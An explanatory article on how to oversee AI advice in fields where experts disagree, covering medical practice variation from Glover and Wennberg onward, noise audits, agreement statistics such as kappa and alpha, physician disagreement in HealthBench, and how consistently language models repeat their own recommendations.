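# Judging AI advice when experts do not agree on good practice

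## Unusual advice, unsafe advice and the lack of an agreed standard

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give advice that once came only from trained professionals, such as which drug to prescribe or whether to settle a lawsuit. The person overseeing this advice may be a doctor deciding whether to follow it, or a regulator deciding whether hospitals may use the system at all. Overseers usually ask what competent experts would do in the same case, and become suspicious when the AI proposes something else. This works where experts agree, but in much of medicine, and in parts of law, research and mental health care, competent experts do widely different things. A mismatch between the AI and an expert may then reveal very little about the quality of the advice. Most of the evidence on such disagreement comes from medicine, where researchers have studied it since the 1930s.

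Take a doctor treating a patient with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The patient's blood vessels have widened and begun to leak, and his blood pressure is falling. The doctor has two main ways to raise it. Fluid through a vein refills the vessels, but too much of it ends up in the lungs and other tissues. A vasopressor, a drug that narrows the vessels, raises the pressure directly, but too much can strain the heart or starve the gut of blood. She has to choose a dose of each, and nobody knows the best doses for this patient. An AI now suggests much less fluid and more vasopressor than most of her colleagues would give. (The case is realistic: researchers published such a system, the AI Clinician, in 2018.)

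She can ask how many of her colleagues would do the same. A recommendation is *unusual* if few qualified experts would give it in the same case. She can also ask what the doses are likely to do to the patient. A recommendation is *unsafe* if its expected harm clearly exceeds its expected benefit, however many experts would give it. The definition uses expected harm and benefit because what happens to one patient may not show whether the dose was sensible.

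Unusual advice can be safe or unsafe, and so can common advice. People readily assume that unusual advice is unsafe, and they are often right to, because experts have learned to avoid many of the worst mistakes.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | Aspirin for a heart attack | Keyhole surgery on a knee with osteoarthritis, as many surgeons practised it in the 2000s |
| **Unusual** | Leaving a child's healthy tonsils in place, in a town where most children lose theirs | Ten times the intended dose of a vasopressor |

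An overseer who compares advice with common practice will approve the aspirin and stop the overdose, but will also question the doctor who leaves the tonsils alone and approve the knee operation.

Common but harmful practice is the hardest of the four to catch because it looks normal to reviewers. Australian surgeons performed knee arthroscopy, a keyhole operation, at high rates in the 2000s, while evidence mounted that most people with osteoarthritis gained nothing from it, as Giles, Buchan and colleagues (2024) recount in *What next for the Australian Atlas of Healthcare Variation series?* The harm to each patient is small by surgical standards, but most of these patients took on the risks of surgery without any benefit. In 2018 the government stopped paying for the procedure in knees with osteoarthritis. Between 2013 and 2023 the rate among people aged 55 and over fell from 495 to 209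 per 100,000. An AI that advised against the operation in 2010 would have been right for most patients with osteoarthritis, even though it would have disagreed with many surgeons.

Doctors may also continue a treatment after the evidence for it has changed. In 2021, a national body in Norway decided that surgeons should no longer offer acromial resection, which shaves bone from the top of the shoulder, as standard treatment for a pinched tendon. *Reducing unwarranted variation in low-value health care in Norway* (Tjomsland, Drewes and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons still did 3,340 of these operations in 2023. Repairs of torn shoulder tendons fell only from 77 to 74 per 100,000 people over a decade, despite randomised trials. If a panel of working surgeons sets the standard for judging an AI's advice, that standard could be years out of date.

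### How researchers discovered practice variation

Practice variation means differences in what experts do for similar cases. Its history starts in 1938, when the British physician J. Alison Glover published tonsillectomy rates for schoolchildren that differed between districts for no obvious medical reason. Glover's figures, which Goodman (2019) reproduces, ranged from 1.0 operation per 100 children in Cambridge to 5.7 in Blyth, with London at 2.2 and Oxford at 3.1. Officials also counted 42,004 tonsillectomies among elementary school children in England and Wales in 1919, 110,239 in 1931 and 73,259 in 1934. A change in doctors' opinions is a more plausible explanation for the fall after 1931 than a change in children's throats.

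A few years before Glover's paper, the American Child Health Association had doctors examine 1,000 schoolchildren in New York. About 60% had already had their tonsils removed. According to an account quoted in Safer Healthcare Ireland's *Tonsillectomy* (2011), the doctors judged that nearly half of the remaining children needed the operation, and a second group of doctors then recommended it for 40% of the children the first group had passed over. After a third round, only 65 of the 1,000 children had neither had the operation nor been advised to have it, going by the figures in *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*.

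If the first doctors had been reliably detecting a condition, the second group should have found few cases left. Instead, they picked out nearly as large a share. The doctors seem to have had a rough idea of what proportion of children should need surgery, and to have found that proportion in whichever children they saw. (Statisticians now measure this sort of inconsistency with statistics such as kappa, the agreement between judges beyond what chance would produce.) Decades later, Ayanian and Berwick (1991) found a smaller effect of the same kind. In *Do Physicians Have a Bias toward Action?*, they gave paediatricians written cases in which earlier reviewers had been least inclined to act. The new doctors were more inclined to put tubes in the children's ears, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). They may also have been more inclined to order X-rays, but the evidence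 for this was weaker (p = 0.076).

The subject became a research field with John Wennberg, a physician and epidemiologist who planned health services for Vermont. He expected to find rural districts that got too little care. He and Alan Gittelsohn divided the state into 13 hospital service areas by assigning each town to the hospital its residents used most. They then used hospital records, surveys and insurance claims to work out what care people in each area received. Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, describe large differences between areas in admissions, operations and spending per head, even though the state was small and rather uniform. Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, took the differences as a sign of considerable uncertainty about how well various services, and various amounts of them, worked.

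Whether advice is unusual depends on which group of experts it is compared with, so an overseer who picks a different group can get a different answer about the same advice. Wennberg's children, for example, went to school in Waterbury, Vermont, but the family lived about 100 yards from the Stowe school district. Mahar's *Braveheart*, a profile of Wennberg, reports that 70% of the children in Stowe had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, against 20% in Waterbury. Kent Stater's *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment* reports a more than tenfold difference between two other Vermont towns, Morrisville and Middlebury. A doctor who left a child's tonsils alone was therefore doing something unusual in Stowe but ordinary ten miles away, although the risk to the child was the same in both places.

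Wennberg and Gittelsohn admitted that they could not tell which rate was right, but they thought too much care was as real a possibility as too little. Medical journals rejected their paper before *Science* accepted it. The harm included three deaths after tonsillectomies in Vermont between 1969 and 1973 and in Maine in 1973, according to Mahar, who draws on Wennberg's later work. After adjusting for age, the researchers also found that people in the Vermont areas with more care and higher spending did not live longer. Death rates do not measure benefits such as fewer sore throats, but this finding is evidence against the idea that the low-rate areas were dangerously short of care.

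### Unwarranted variation and Wennberg's three kinds of care

Wennberg called variation in care *unwarranted* when nothing in the patients' condition, their preferences or the evidence could explain it. He and his colleagues came to divide care into three kinds, according to what should determine how often doctors give it.

*Effective care* has high benefit and low risk, so nearly everyone who qualifies should get it. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* gives as examples childhood immunisation, and aspirin and beta blockers (drugs that slow the heart) for heart attacks. It puts the right rate of treatment close to 100%, so a low rate means that doctors are failing patients.

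In *preference-sensitive care*, there are at least two reasonable options with different risks and benefits, and the choice should depend on what the patient wants. Wennberg's group found an example of this when they asked doctors in Maine why surgery rates for an enlarged prostate differed so much between communities. Some doctors operated early to prevent later problems, while others operated to relieve symptoms and were willing to wait if the symptoms were bearable. Bronner and Goodman point out that such differences often reflect the physician's preference, and that an informed patient might choose differently.

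*Supply-sensitive care* is care that patients receive more often where there are more beds, specialists or machines. Doctors in Boston used twice as many resources on their patients as doctors in New Haven. Both cities had prestigious academic hospitals, and their death rates were nearly the same after adjustment for age, sex and race. Boston's hospitals used much of their extra capacity to admit patients whom doctors could reasonably have sent home.

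How to judge an AI's departure from common practice depends on the kind of care. If the AI omits aspirin for a heart attack, it should have a reason, such as an allergy. If it advises waiting where most surgeons would operate on a prostate, the sensible response is to ask what the patient prefers. If it would send home a patient whom doctors in Boston would have admitted, those doctors' habits are poor grounds for calling the advice wrong.

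The sepsis case does not fit neatly into this scheme. Treating a collapsing blood pressure is effective care, and a doctor who did nothing would be wrong by any standard. The exact mix of fluid and vasopressor is harder to classify, because a patient in shock can seldom weigh options and supply doesn't determine the dose when the ward has plenty of both. That leaves professional uncertainty, which Wennberg had found behind much of the variation in Vermont.

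Toronto researchers Tang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested predictions based on the scheme in *Developing Resident-Sensitive Quality Measures for Internal Medicine*. They expected trainee doctors to order well-supported care almost always, to order care without good evidence almost never, and to differ over discretionary care. Across 793 trainees and 132,291 hospital admissions, questionable blood transfusions were rare, as expected, occurring in 0.2% of eligible admissions. But trainees ordered first-line antibiotics for pneumonia much less often than expected. The median trainee's patients got them in 52% of admissions, and the middle half of trainees ranged from 40% to 65%.

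This apparently serious failure of effective care was partly a result of how the researchers counted orders. The 52% includes drugs that emergency doctors had ordered before the trainee took over, but leaves out anything ordered after the night shift ended at 8 am. In another 23% of pneumonia admissions, the first order came within the next 24 hours, with many of these orders placed between 8 and 10 am. The proportion of pneumonia admissions with an order ranged from 22.5% to 75.8%, depending on which hours the researchers counted.

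### The dispute over warranted variation

Some variation in care is good medicine, and critics of Wennberg's approach complain that maps of varying rates make every difference look like a fault. Greenhalgh, Darbyshire and colleagues (2024), in *What is quality in long covid care?*, also came to see some variation as good medicine, although they had set out to reduce unwarranted variation among ten British clinics for long covid, the lingering symptoms that follow some coronavirus infections. No large randomised trial of any treatment existed when they began. The clinics standardised some of their work, and the researchers found an explanation for much of the remaining variation after sitting in on 45 team meetings and watching 50 consultations. The clinics served different patients, many of whom had several illnesses at once, and general guidelines needed a lot of adapting to each patient.

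*Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* describes Wennberg's "unwarranted" variation as a residual category: the variation left after the researcher has accounted for the acceptable reasons. But a researcher can account only for reasons that somebody recorded. If the records leave out how frail the patients were, or what they asked for, differences justified by those reasons will be counted as unwarranted.

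Researchers who followed Wennberg largely concede the point about data. The Australian Atlas, a series of reports that map health care by area, does not separate warranted from unwarranted variation, so Giles and colleagues look for warning signs, such as a group with a heavy burden of disease and a low rate of treatment for it. The Norwegian programme looked for regions where differences between patients explained less than half of the variation. The question is still unresolved for tonsillectomy. Tran, Liew and colleagues (2021), in *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy*, cite a 2015 report of a 6.5-fold difference across Australia, but such comparisons cannot show which rate is right.

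Still, it is hard to believe that hidden medical needs explain why similar people in the neighbouring towns of Stowe and Waterbury get an operation at such different rates. Even for preference-sensitive care, *Ethical issues with geographical variations in the provision of health care services* treats large differences within a homogeneous population as a reason for concern. The critics' objection has more force for single cases, because nobody can tell from a regional rate whether a particular child needed surgery. Likewise, the doctor with the sepsis patient cannot tell from the rarity of the AI's doses whether the AI has made a mistake or has responded to something about this patient that her colleagues would also act on if they noticed it.

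### Ground truth and cheap checks

The doctor lacks *ground truth*, a correct answer established independently of the opinions being tested. When a radiologist and an AI disagree about a lump, a biopsy can often show which of them was right. No similar test exists for the sepsis doses, because the patient gets one combination and, whether he lives or dies, nobody sees what would have happened on the other. Polling ten specialists would tell the doctor what specialists think, but they may share a mistake, as doctors did when they routinely removed tonsils.

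AI researchers study a closely related problem called *scalable oversight*, which is how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. An overseer might have the AI break its reasoning into steps small enough to check, or have a second AI look for flaws. Much of this work starts from the worry that AI will come to know more than its supervisors. The sepsis doctor has a further difficulty, because her whole profession lacks the answer. Even if a method let her judge the advice as well as the best specialist, other specialists would still disagree.

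In mathematics, an AI might produce a proof by a route that no mathematician would have taken. If the AI writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, but this is usually far less work than following the argument. Once both checks succeed, it doesn't matter how many experts would have argued the same way. The doctor has no program that can check a dose this way. To find out whether the AI's choices are better than her colleagues', she would need outcomes from a large number of patients, and she has to treat her current patient before she could collect them.

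## Measuring how much experts disagree

Nobody can look up the right doses for the sepsis patient, but his hospital can measure how much its own doctors differ in treating patients like him, and it should do so before it tests the AI. If ten doctors would choose nearly the same doses, a very different suggestion from the AI is suspect. If their choices would vary widely, the AI's suggestion may fall within their range, and the doctor who found it strange may not know what her colleagues do.

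*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a *noise audit*, in which an organisation gives the same cases to many of its professionals, who judge them separately, and measures how much their answers vary. Because the method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, it suits problems without ground truth, but it can't show who is right.

### How to run the study

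The hospital could start with 100 consecutive sepsis patients from its records, and stop each record at the moment when a doctor had to choose the doses. People who pick cases by hand may choose memorable ones, which could easily be the ones doctors argue about. Some dangerous situations, such as a patient whose heart cannot cope with more fluid, may turn up only two or three times in 100 cases, so the hospital can add more of them and correct for this in the analysis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes a similar approach to testing DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Researchers sampled patients in groups, rather than purely at random, to get more precise estimates of reliability.

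Each doctor then writes down her doses without seeing the AI's or anyone else's. Discussion would hide the disagreement that the hospital wants to measure. For example, when three leading specialists set reference diagnoses for 240 breast biopsies, all three agreed on only 180 before they talked, but they finished with one agreed answer for every case.

Two doctors per case are enough to detect disagreement, but not to show what kind it is. In HealthBench, OpenAI's large test of medical AI, 94% of the cases analysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) had exactly two physician graders, so nearly every disagreement is one against one. With ten doctors per case, the hospital could tell a lone dissenter from an even split, and an overseer should treat those very differently.

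Researchers should show each doctor some of the same cases again weeks later, mixed in with new ones. Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish *level noise* (some people are stricter than others overall), *pattern noise* (people react differently to particular cases) and *occasion noise* (the same person judges the same case differently on another day). Researchers need repeated cases to separate the last two. A doctor who consistently gives less fluid to patients with weak hearts has a view that the hospital can examine, but a doctor who gives the same patient one litre in March and three in May may not have a view.

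Occasion noise, the variation in one expert's judgments of the same case at different times, can be large. For *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists read the same 60 breast biopsy slides twice, at least nine months apart. According to figures in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, they repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases of atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. Two pathologists are unlikely to agree with each other more often than one agrees with her own earlier diagnosis.

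The hospital should report the spread of answers for each case as well as the average. Suppose half the doctors would give a patient one litre of fluid and the other half would give three. An AI that suggested two litres would look typical compared with the average, but its advice would be unusual because none of the doctors would give that amount.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Doses are numbers, and a chart can show how they scatter. Overseers often collect verdicts instead, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and then need a statistic for how well the judges agree. The simplest is percent agreement:

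percent agreement = cases with the same verdict ÷ all cases

Suppose two reviewers judge 100 of an AI's recommendations. Both call the same 85 safe and the same 5 unsafe. Of the remaining 10, only the first reviewer calls 5 unsafe, and only the second calls the other 5 unsafe. They agree on 90% of the recommendations.

That sounds good until one asks how often they would have agreed by luck. Each reviewer called 90 of the 100 safe. If both had handed out verdicts at random at that rate, they would both have said "safe" in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both "unsafe" in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), and so would have agreed 82% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Beyond kappa* gives the formal definition, which comes to:

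kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

Now keep the agreement at 90% but change how many recommendations the reviewers consider unsafe:

| Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Reviewers split | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
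|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

Kappa is lower when unsafe recommendations are rare, because reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree on most cases whatever their skill. This leaves little room for agreement above chance, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. In a set of 100 recommendations, one disagreement lowers kappa by 0.02 when the reviewers call half of them unsafe, and by almost 0.06 when they call a tenth unsafe.

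When two reviewers both pass most recommendations because most really are safe, kappa discounts their agreement as chance. Some statisticians regard this as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds that Cohen's formula models chance as if raters always guessed, which they don't, and that kappa tends to understate agreement on rare diseases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that the paradox can also arise when one evaluator simply favours one verdict.

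A kappa as low as 0.44 is a useful warning for an overseer who is looking for danger, although the critics are right that it does not prove the reviewers are poor judges. Percent agreement is the same in all three rows, but when one reviewer calls a recommendation unsafe, the other agrees 45 times out of 50 in the first row, 5 times out of 10 in the second, and never in the third. The best protection is to publish the counts, because anyone can then see that the reviewers in the second row flagged 15 recommendations between them and agreed on 5.

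Kappas from different sets of cases are also hard to compare. Other things being equal, kappa is higher when judges use all the categories about equally often, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains. Kappa is also imprecise when there are few dangerous cases. For the second row, a common approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, which covers nearly the whole range from chance to excellent agreement. The hospital would need more recommendations, especially dangerous ones, to get a useful estimate.

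### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of judges, even if some skipped some cases. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can treat ratings of 1 and 4 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 3 and 4.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from a given source. A high ICC is good when the source is the items being rated, because the ratings then mostly reflect real differences between them, but bad when the source is the raters, because the result then depends on who did the rating. Borgohain and Mariathas report an ICC of 2.4% for the physicians in HealthBench, so differences in how strictly physicians grade account for very little of the variation. They also compare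 this number with an ICC of 0.43 from another evaluation, which is a mistake because that figure measures how well clinicians agreed.

The choice of statistic can reverse a result. In *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions*, six evaluators used a 1-to-5 scale to score the two models' reasoning on exam questions. They agreed much more about ChatGPT than about GPT-4 when agreement was measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0.62 against 0.23), but more about GPT-4 when it was measured by Gwet's AC2 (0.92 against 0.76), a statistic designed to resist the kappa paradox. GPT-4's scores were bunched near the top of the scale, and when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, alpha counts a one-point difference as serious disagreement.

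The verbal labels for kappa also vary. The DSM-5 researchers called any kappa from 0.40 to 0.59 "good", while Borgohain and Mariathas, following an older convention, call 0.43 "moderate". A hospital should decide what level of agreement it needs before it sees the results.

### Reliability in medicine

Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight American states each diagnosed 60 of the breast biopsies mentioned above, from one slide per case. They matched the specialists' agreed diagnosis 75.3% of the time. They matched it for 96% of invasive cancers, but for only 48% of cases of atypia, which is on the border between harmless and worrying.

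The 75% figure is a poor guide to daily work because the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases. *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, in The ASCO Post, reports a later estimate that the specialists would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses in ordinary practice. But among women whose pathologist reported atypia, the specialists would call the diagnosis too severe in 53.6% of cases and too mild in another 8.6%. An overseer who read only the average would wrongly conclude that breast pathology is reliable for these patients, for whom a second opinion matters most.

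Psychiatrists have no slide to examine, so in the DSM-5 field trials two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods and without knowing earlier diagnoses. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports that of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients to estimate agreement, 14 reached a kappa of at least 0.40 and three fell below 0.20. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common reasons for seeing a psychiatrist.

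At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed depression in 36% of patients, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.25. These figures imply that when one clinician diagnosed depression, the other did so only about 52% of the time. For PTSD at the same site, the corresponding figure was about 82%.

Agreement also varied by location. Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic agreed well about bipolar I disorder (0.73), but those in San Antonio did not (0.27), so the pooled figure of 0.56 is a poor estimate of agreement at either site.

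*The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* recounts the criticism that the depression result drew. The researchers had expected lower figures than in the trials for the previous edition, with some reason. Those trials had used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, and often both raters watched a recording of the same interview, so they could not disagree because a patient had told them different things. The harder DSM-5 design comes closer to measuring what an overseer needs to know, since real patients see one clinician at a time and do not always tell the same story.

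### Reliability when physicians grade AI answers

HealthBench applies the same idea to AI advice. A physician reads a conversation about health and an AI's response to it, then marks one criterion for a good response as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

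HealthBench reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, which is hard to reconcile with a split rate of 22.5%. The reported figures are probably lower because they come from a score that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, even though one is much rarer. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so disagreement about the failures lowers such a score. As in the table above, chance accounts for some of the agreement. Two graders who each passed 77% of cases at random would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of a little under 0.4 for the whole collection.

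Physicians disagree most often, in 30% of cases, over whether the AI asked for missing information, and least often, in 19%, over whether it expressed the right amount of uncertainty. Missing information is also one of the causes of disagreement. Emergency referrals have the second-highest rate, at 26%. Whether a response handles a possible emergency properly is about as close to a pure safety question as HealthBench gets, so one cannot assume that experts who disagree about good advice will agree about danger.

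Experts agree even less when they score on finer scales. In June 2026, Oermann and colleagues published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of three general-purpose AI models and two specialised medical tools. Twelve clinicians scored the answers to 100 real clinical questions from 1 to 4 on each of four qualities, with three clinicians per item. *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth* (Lee, 2026) reports that their alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Agreement rose to a respectable level when the researchers reduced the scores to acceptable or unacceptable.

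The improvement makes sense, because a clinician who scores an answer 3 and one who scores it 4 may both think it perfectly usable. Still, the low alpha is a problem for anyone who wants to rank products by small differences in average score. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the specialised tools that lost, also called for the study to be retracted, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method, according to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals.

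A smaller study also suggests that how much experts agree depends on what they are asked. Experts rated AI answers to patients' questions about kidney tumours for accuracy, clarity and other qualities. *How Accurate Is AI* reports that they agreed most on potential harm, with a kappa of 0.64. HealthBench's emergency cases suggest the opposite. An overseer would do best to ask her own reviewers both which option is best and which options are dangerous, and measure agreement on each question.

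### Reliability outside medicine

Experts outside medicine also disagree widely. *Noise* opens with a noise audit in which an insurance company's underwriters each priced the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so if one asked for a premium of $9,500, another might well ask for $16,700. The company had not noticed because only one underwriter normally prices each case. For the same reason, most hospitals have not noticed how much their clinicians differ on the sepsis doses.

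In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading conference on AI research, tested how much its reviewers agreed by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the results and found that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores were unrelated to later citations.

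The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) estimated that about half the accepted papers would change if the process ran again. The committees agreed on the other 77%, but each rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on many of them by chance.

Experts can also reach different answers from identical data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Estimates across all the teams ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. If an AI had produced any one of those analyses, a reviewer who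 had done a different one might have called it wrong.

### Whether the AI agrees with itself

An AI's answers to the same question can also differ, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If the sepsis doctor sees "less fluid, more vasopressor" once, she can't tell whether the AI would recommend that every time or might have recommended something else.

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six AI models four hospital decisions on which doctors are known to differ. One was whether to give blood to a patient with heart failure whose haemoglobin had fallen just below the usual threshold. Another was whether to restart a blood thinner two days after a bleeding ulcer. They gave each model every scenario five times, in a fresh session each time, and recorded which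 of two options it chose.

The models disagreed with one another in every scenario, and in two of the four they split three against three. Individual models' answers also varied between runs. Landon and colleagues measured consistency as the share of a model's five answers that matched its most frequent answer, and report values as low as 0.60. This is the lowest possible value, because five yes-or-no answers cannot split more evenly than three to two. Of the 24 pairings of model and scenario, 12 were perfectly consistent and 6 were at this minimum. Five runs are too few to distinguish a weak preference from random answers, so an overseer should use more.

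OpenEvidence, the only specialised medical tool in the test, gave the same recommendation every time, but its advice was not necessarily right. In the bleeding ulcer case, it was the only model that did not mention the patient's risk of a stroke. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also advised every time against sending home a patient with a small rise in a kidney measurement, and it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury in doing so.

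In other tests, models have answered more consistently. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* reports that two older models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, gave the same treatment recommendation for the same patient over ten runs. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 ethical dilemmas three times each. Depending on the model, all three answers matched in 85% to 100% of cases.

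Part of the difference may come from the settings. Mitsuyama and colleagues set the models' "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero. Landon and colleagues left it at the default, as a busy doctor would. The questions also differed, and a model has fewer chances to change its answer in three runs than in five or ten.

Even perfect consistency may mean little, because a model that nearly always answers "no" will give consistent answers whatever the case. The small Llama-3-8B, one of the two models that never changed their answers in the ethics test, answered "no" to five questions out of six. Agreement between models was 79% (kappa 0.55), so a doctor who switched models would often have received different advice.

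These results apply to particular model versions and settings, and newer models have since replaced most of those versions. The hospital would have to run each of its own sepsis cases many times through the version it plans to use, with the settings its doctors will have. It can then compare the spread of the AI's answers with the spread of the doctors'. If the AI's recommended doses for one patient range from one to three litres of fluid, its advice may look unusual or not depending on which answer the doctor happened to get.

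## Finding out why experts disagree

Suppose the hospital's study finds that half its doctors would give the sepsis patient one litre of fluid and the other half would give three. The hospital now knows how far apart they are, but not what to do about it. If the doctors made different guesses about something missing from the record, such as how well his heart pumps, someone should find out. If they weigh the risks differently, more facts may not bring them together. Disagreement has five common causes, which call for different responses:

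| Cause | Sign in the data | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or unclear information | Answers converge when doctors get a missing fact or a clearer question | Ask for the facts |
| Random inconsistency | The same doctor answers differently when she sees the case again | Add raters |
| Differences in skill | Some doctors are right more often when the truth later comes out | Give their answers more weight |
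| Different beliefs about what works | Doctors expect different results from the same treatment | Seek evidence |
| Different values or tolerance for risk | Doctors expect the same results but choose differently | Ask the person affected |

Checking the causes in the table's order makes sense because the earlier ones can be mistaken for the later ones. For example, a doctor who answers partly at random may seem to hold unusual values if she sees each case only once.

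### Missing information

To find the sources of disagreement in HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in the physicians' 60,896 verdicts into three parts. The identity of the physician explained 2.4% of it and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the combination of conversation, response and criterion.

Individual physicians had little effect on the disagreement rate. Removing the votes of the seven whose grading stood out lowered it by only 0.06 percentage points.

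Part of the 81.8% arises because some responses met their criterion and others did not, which adds to the variation even when both graders agree. Going by the published disagreement rate, these agreed differences make up roughly a quarter of that figure. Borgohain and Mariathas instead attribute the full 81.8% to physicians who react differently to particular cases or grade inconsistently.

Hardly anything predicted which cases the physicians would disagree on. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, a model using features such as response length would pick out the disputed one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

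Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, but on 28.0% of cases with *reducible uncertainty*, where a fact was missing or a phrase was ambiguous (odds ratio 2.55). Where the only uncertainty was a medical question that nobody can yet answer, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, which was not measurably different from the rate for cases with no uncertainty (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

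The physicians were grading responses, not choosing treatments, which may explain why real medical ambiguity had no effect. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response was right to admit the uncertainty. The result is therefore weak evidence that experts agree on what to do when medicine has no answer.

The uncertainty labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so they are a poor guide to which cases will be disputed. Supplying missing information could still be worthwhile. If it brought the cases that lack information down to the 13.2% disagreement rate, about 30% of all disagreements in the labelled set would disappear. This estimate is probably optimistic, because conversations with missing information may differ in other ways too, but asking for a fact usually takes little effort. The hospital could ask each doctor which missing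 fact would most change her doses, supply it, and see whether the doctors' answers move closer together.

### Random inconsistency

Some of the disagreement in HealthBench may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time. Nobody knows how much, because no physician graded the same case twice. When pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, they repeated their own diagnosis of atypia 53% of the time, and two different pathologists agreed on it 43% of the time. Most of their disagreement would apparently have remained even if they had shared the same standards.

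Surgeons also change their minds. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which surgeons gave opinions on 19 test cases and later judged them again. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the opinions changed.

Adding raters helps because random errors tend to cancel out. If the errors are independent, averaging four doctors' answers halves the typical random error, and averaging nine cuts it to a third. Averaging does not help if all the doctors make the same mistake, or if they belong to two camps with different reasons for their doses.

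Training and clear rules can also reduce inconsistency. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports on 751 pathologists who learned to measure a protein on tumour cells against fixed cut-offs. When they scored the same samples twice, they reached the same verdict 95.9% of the time at one cut-off and 91.4% at another. But they did the second reading on the second day, so they may have remembered some samples. The breast pathologists waited at least nine months between readings.

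### Differences in skill

An overseer who wants to give skilled experts more weight must first identify them. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports that generalists agreed well with the specialist on some conditions, such as high-grade cancer confined to the milk ducts, but poorly on others. It recommends specific training and standard criteria. That is reasonable, but a comparison with one specialist cannot show who was right about the disputed slides.

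Predictions are a fairer test because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Dlugos and colleagues describe a study in which doctors estimated the long-term risk that transplanted organs would fail. One doctor might occasionally predict a patient's risk correctly, but other doctors were unlikely to be as accurate.

HealthBench provides little evidence about whether differences in skill explain why physicians disagree. Physicians disagreed no less when they graded within their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

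Nobody can mark the sepsis doctors' doses as right or wrong, but the hospital could test related predictions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure will rise after half a litre of fluid. A doctor who predicts this well deserves more weight on that question. She may still be no better than her colleagues at deciding which risks are worth taking. (Where chance decides which doctor a patient sees, researchers can use outcomes to help separate skill from preference.)

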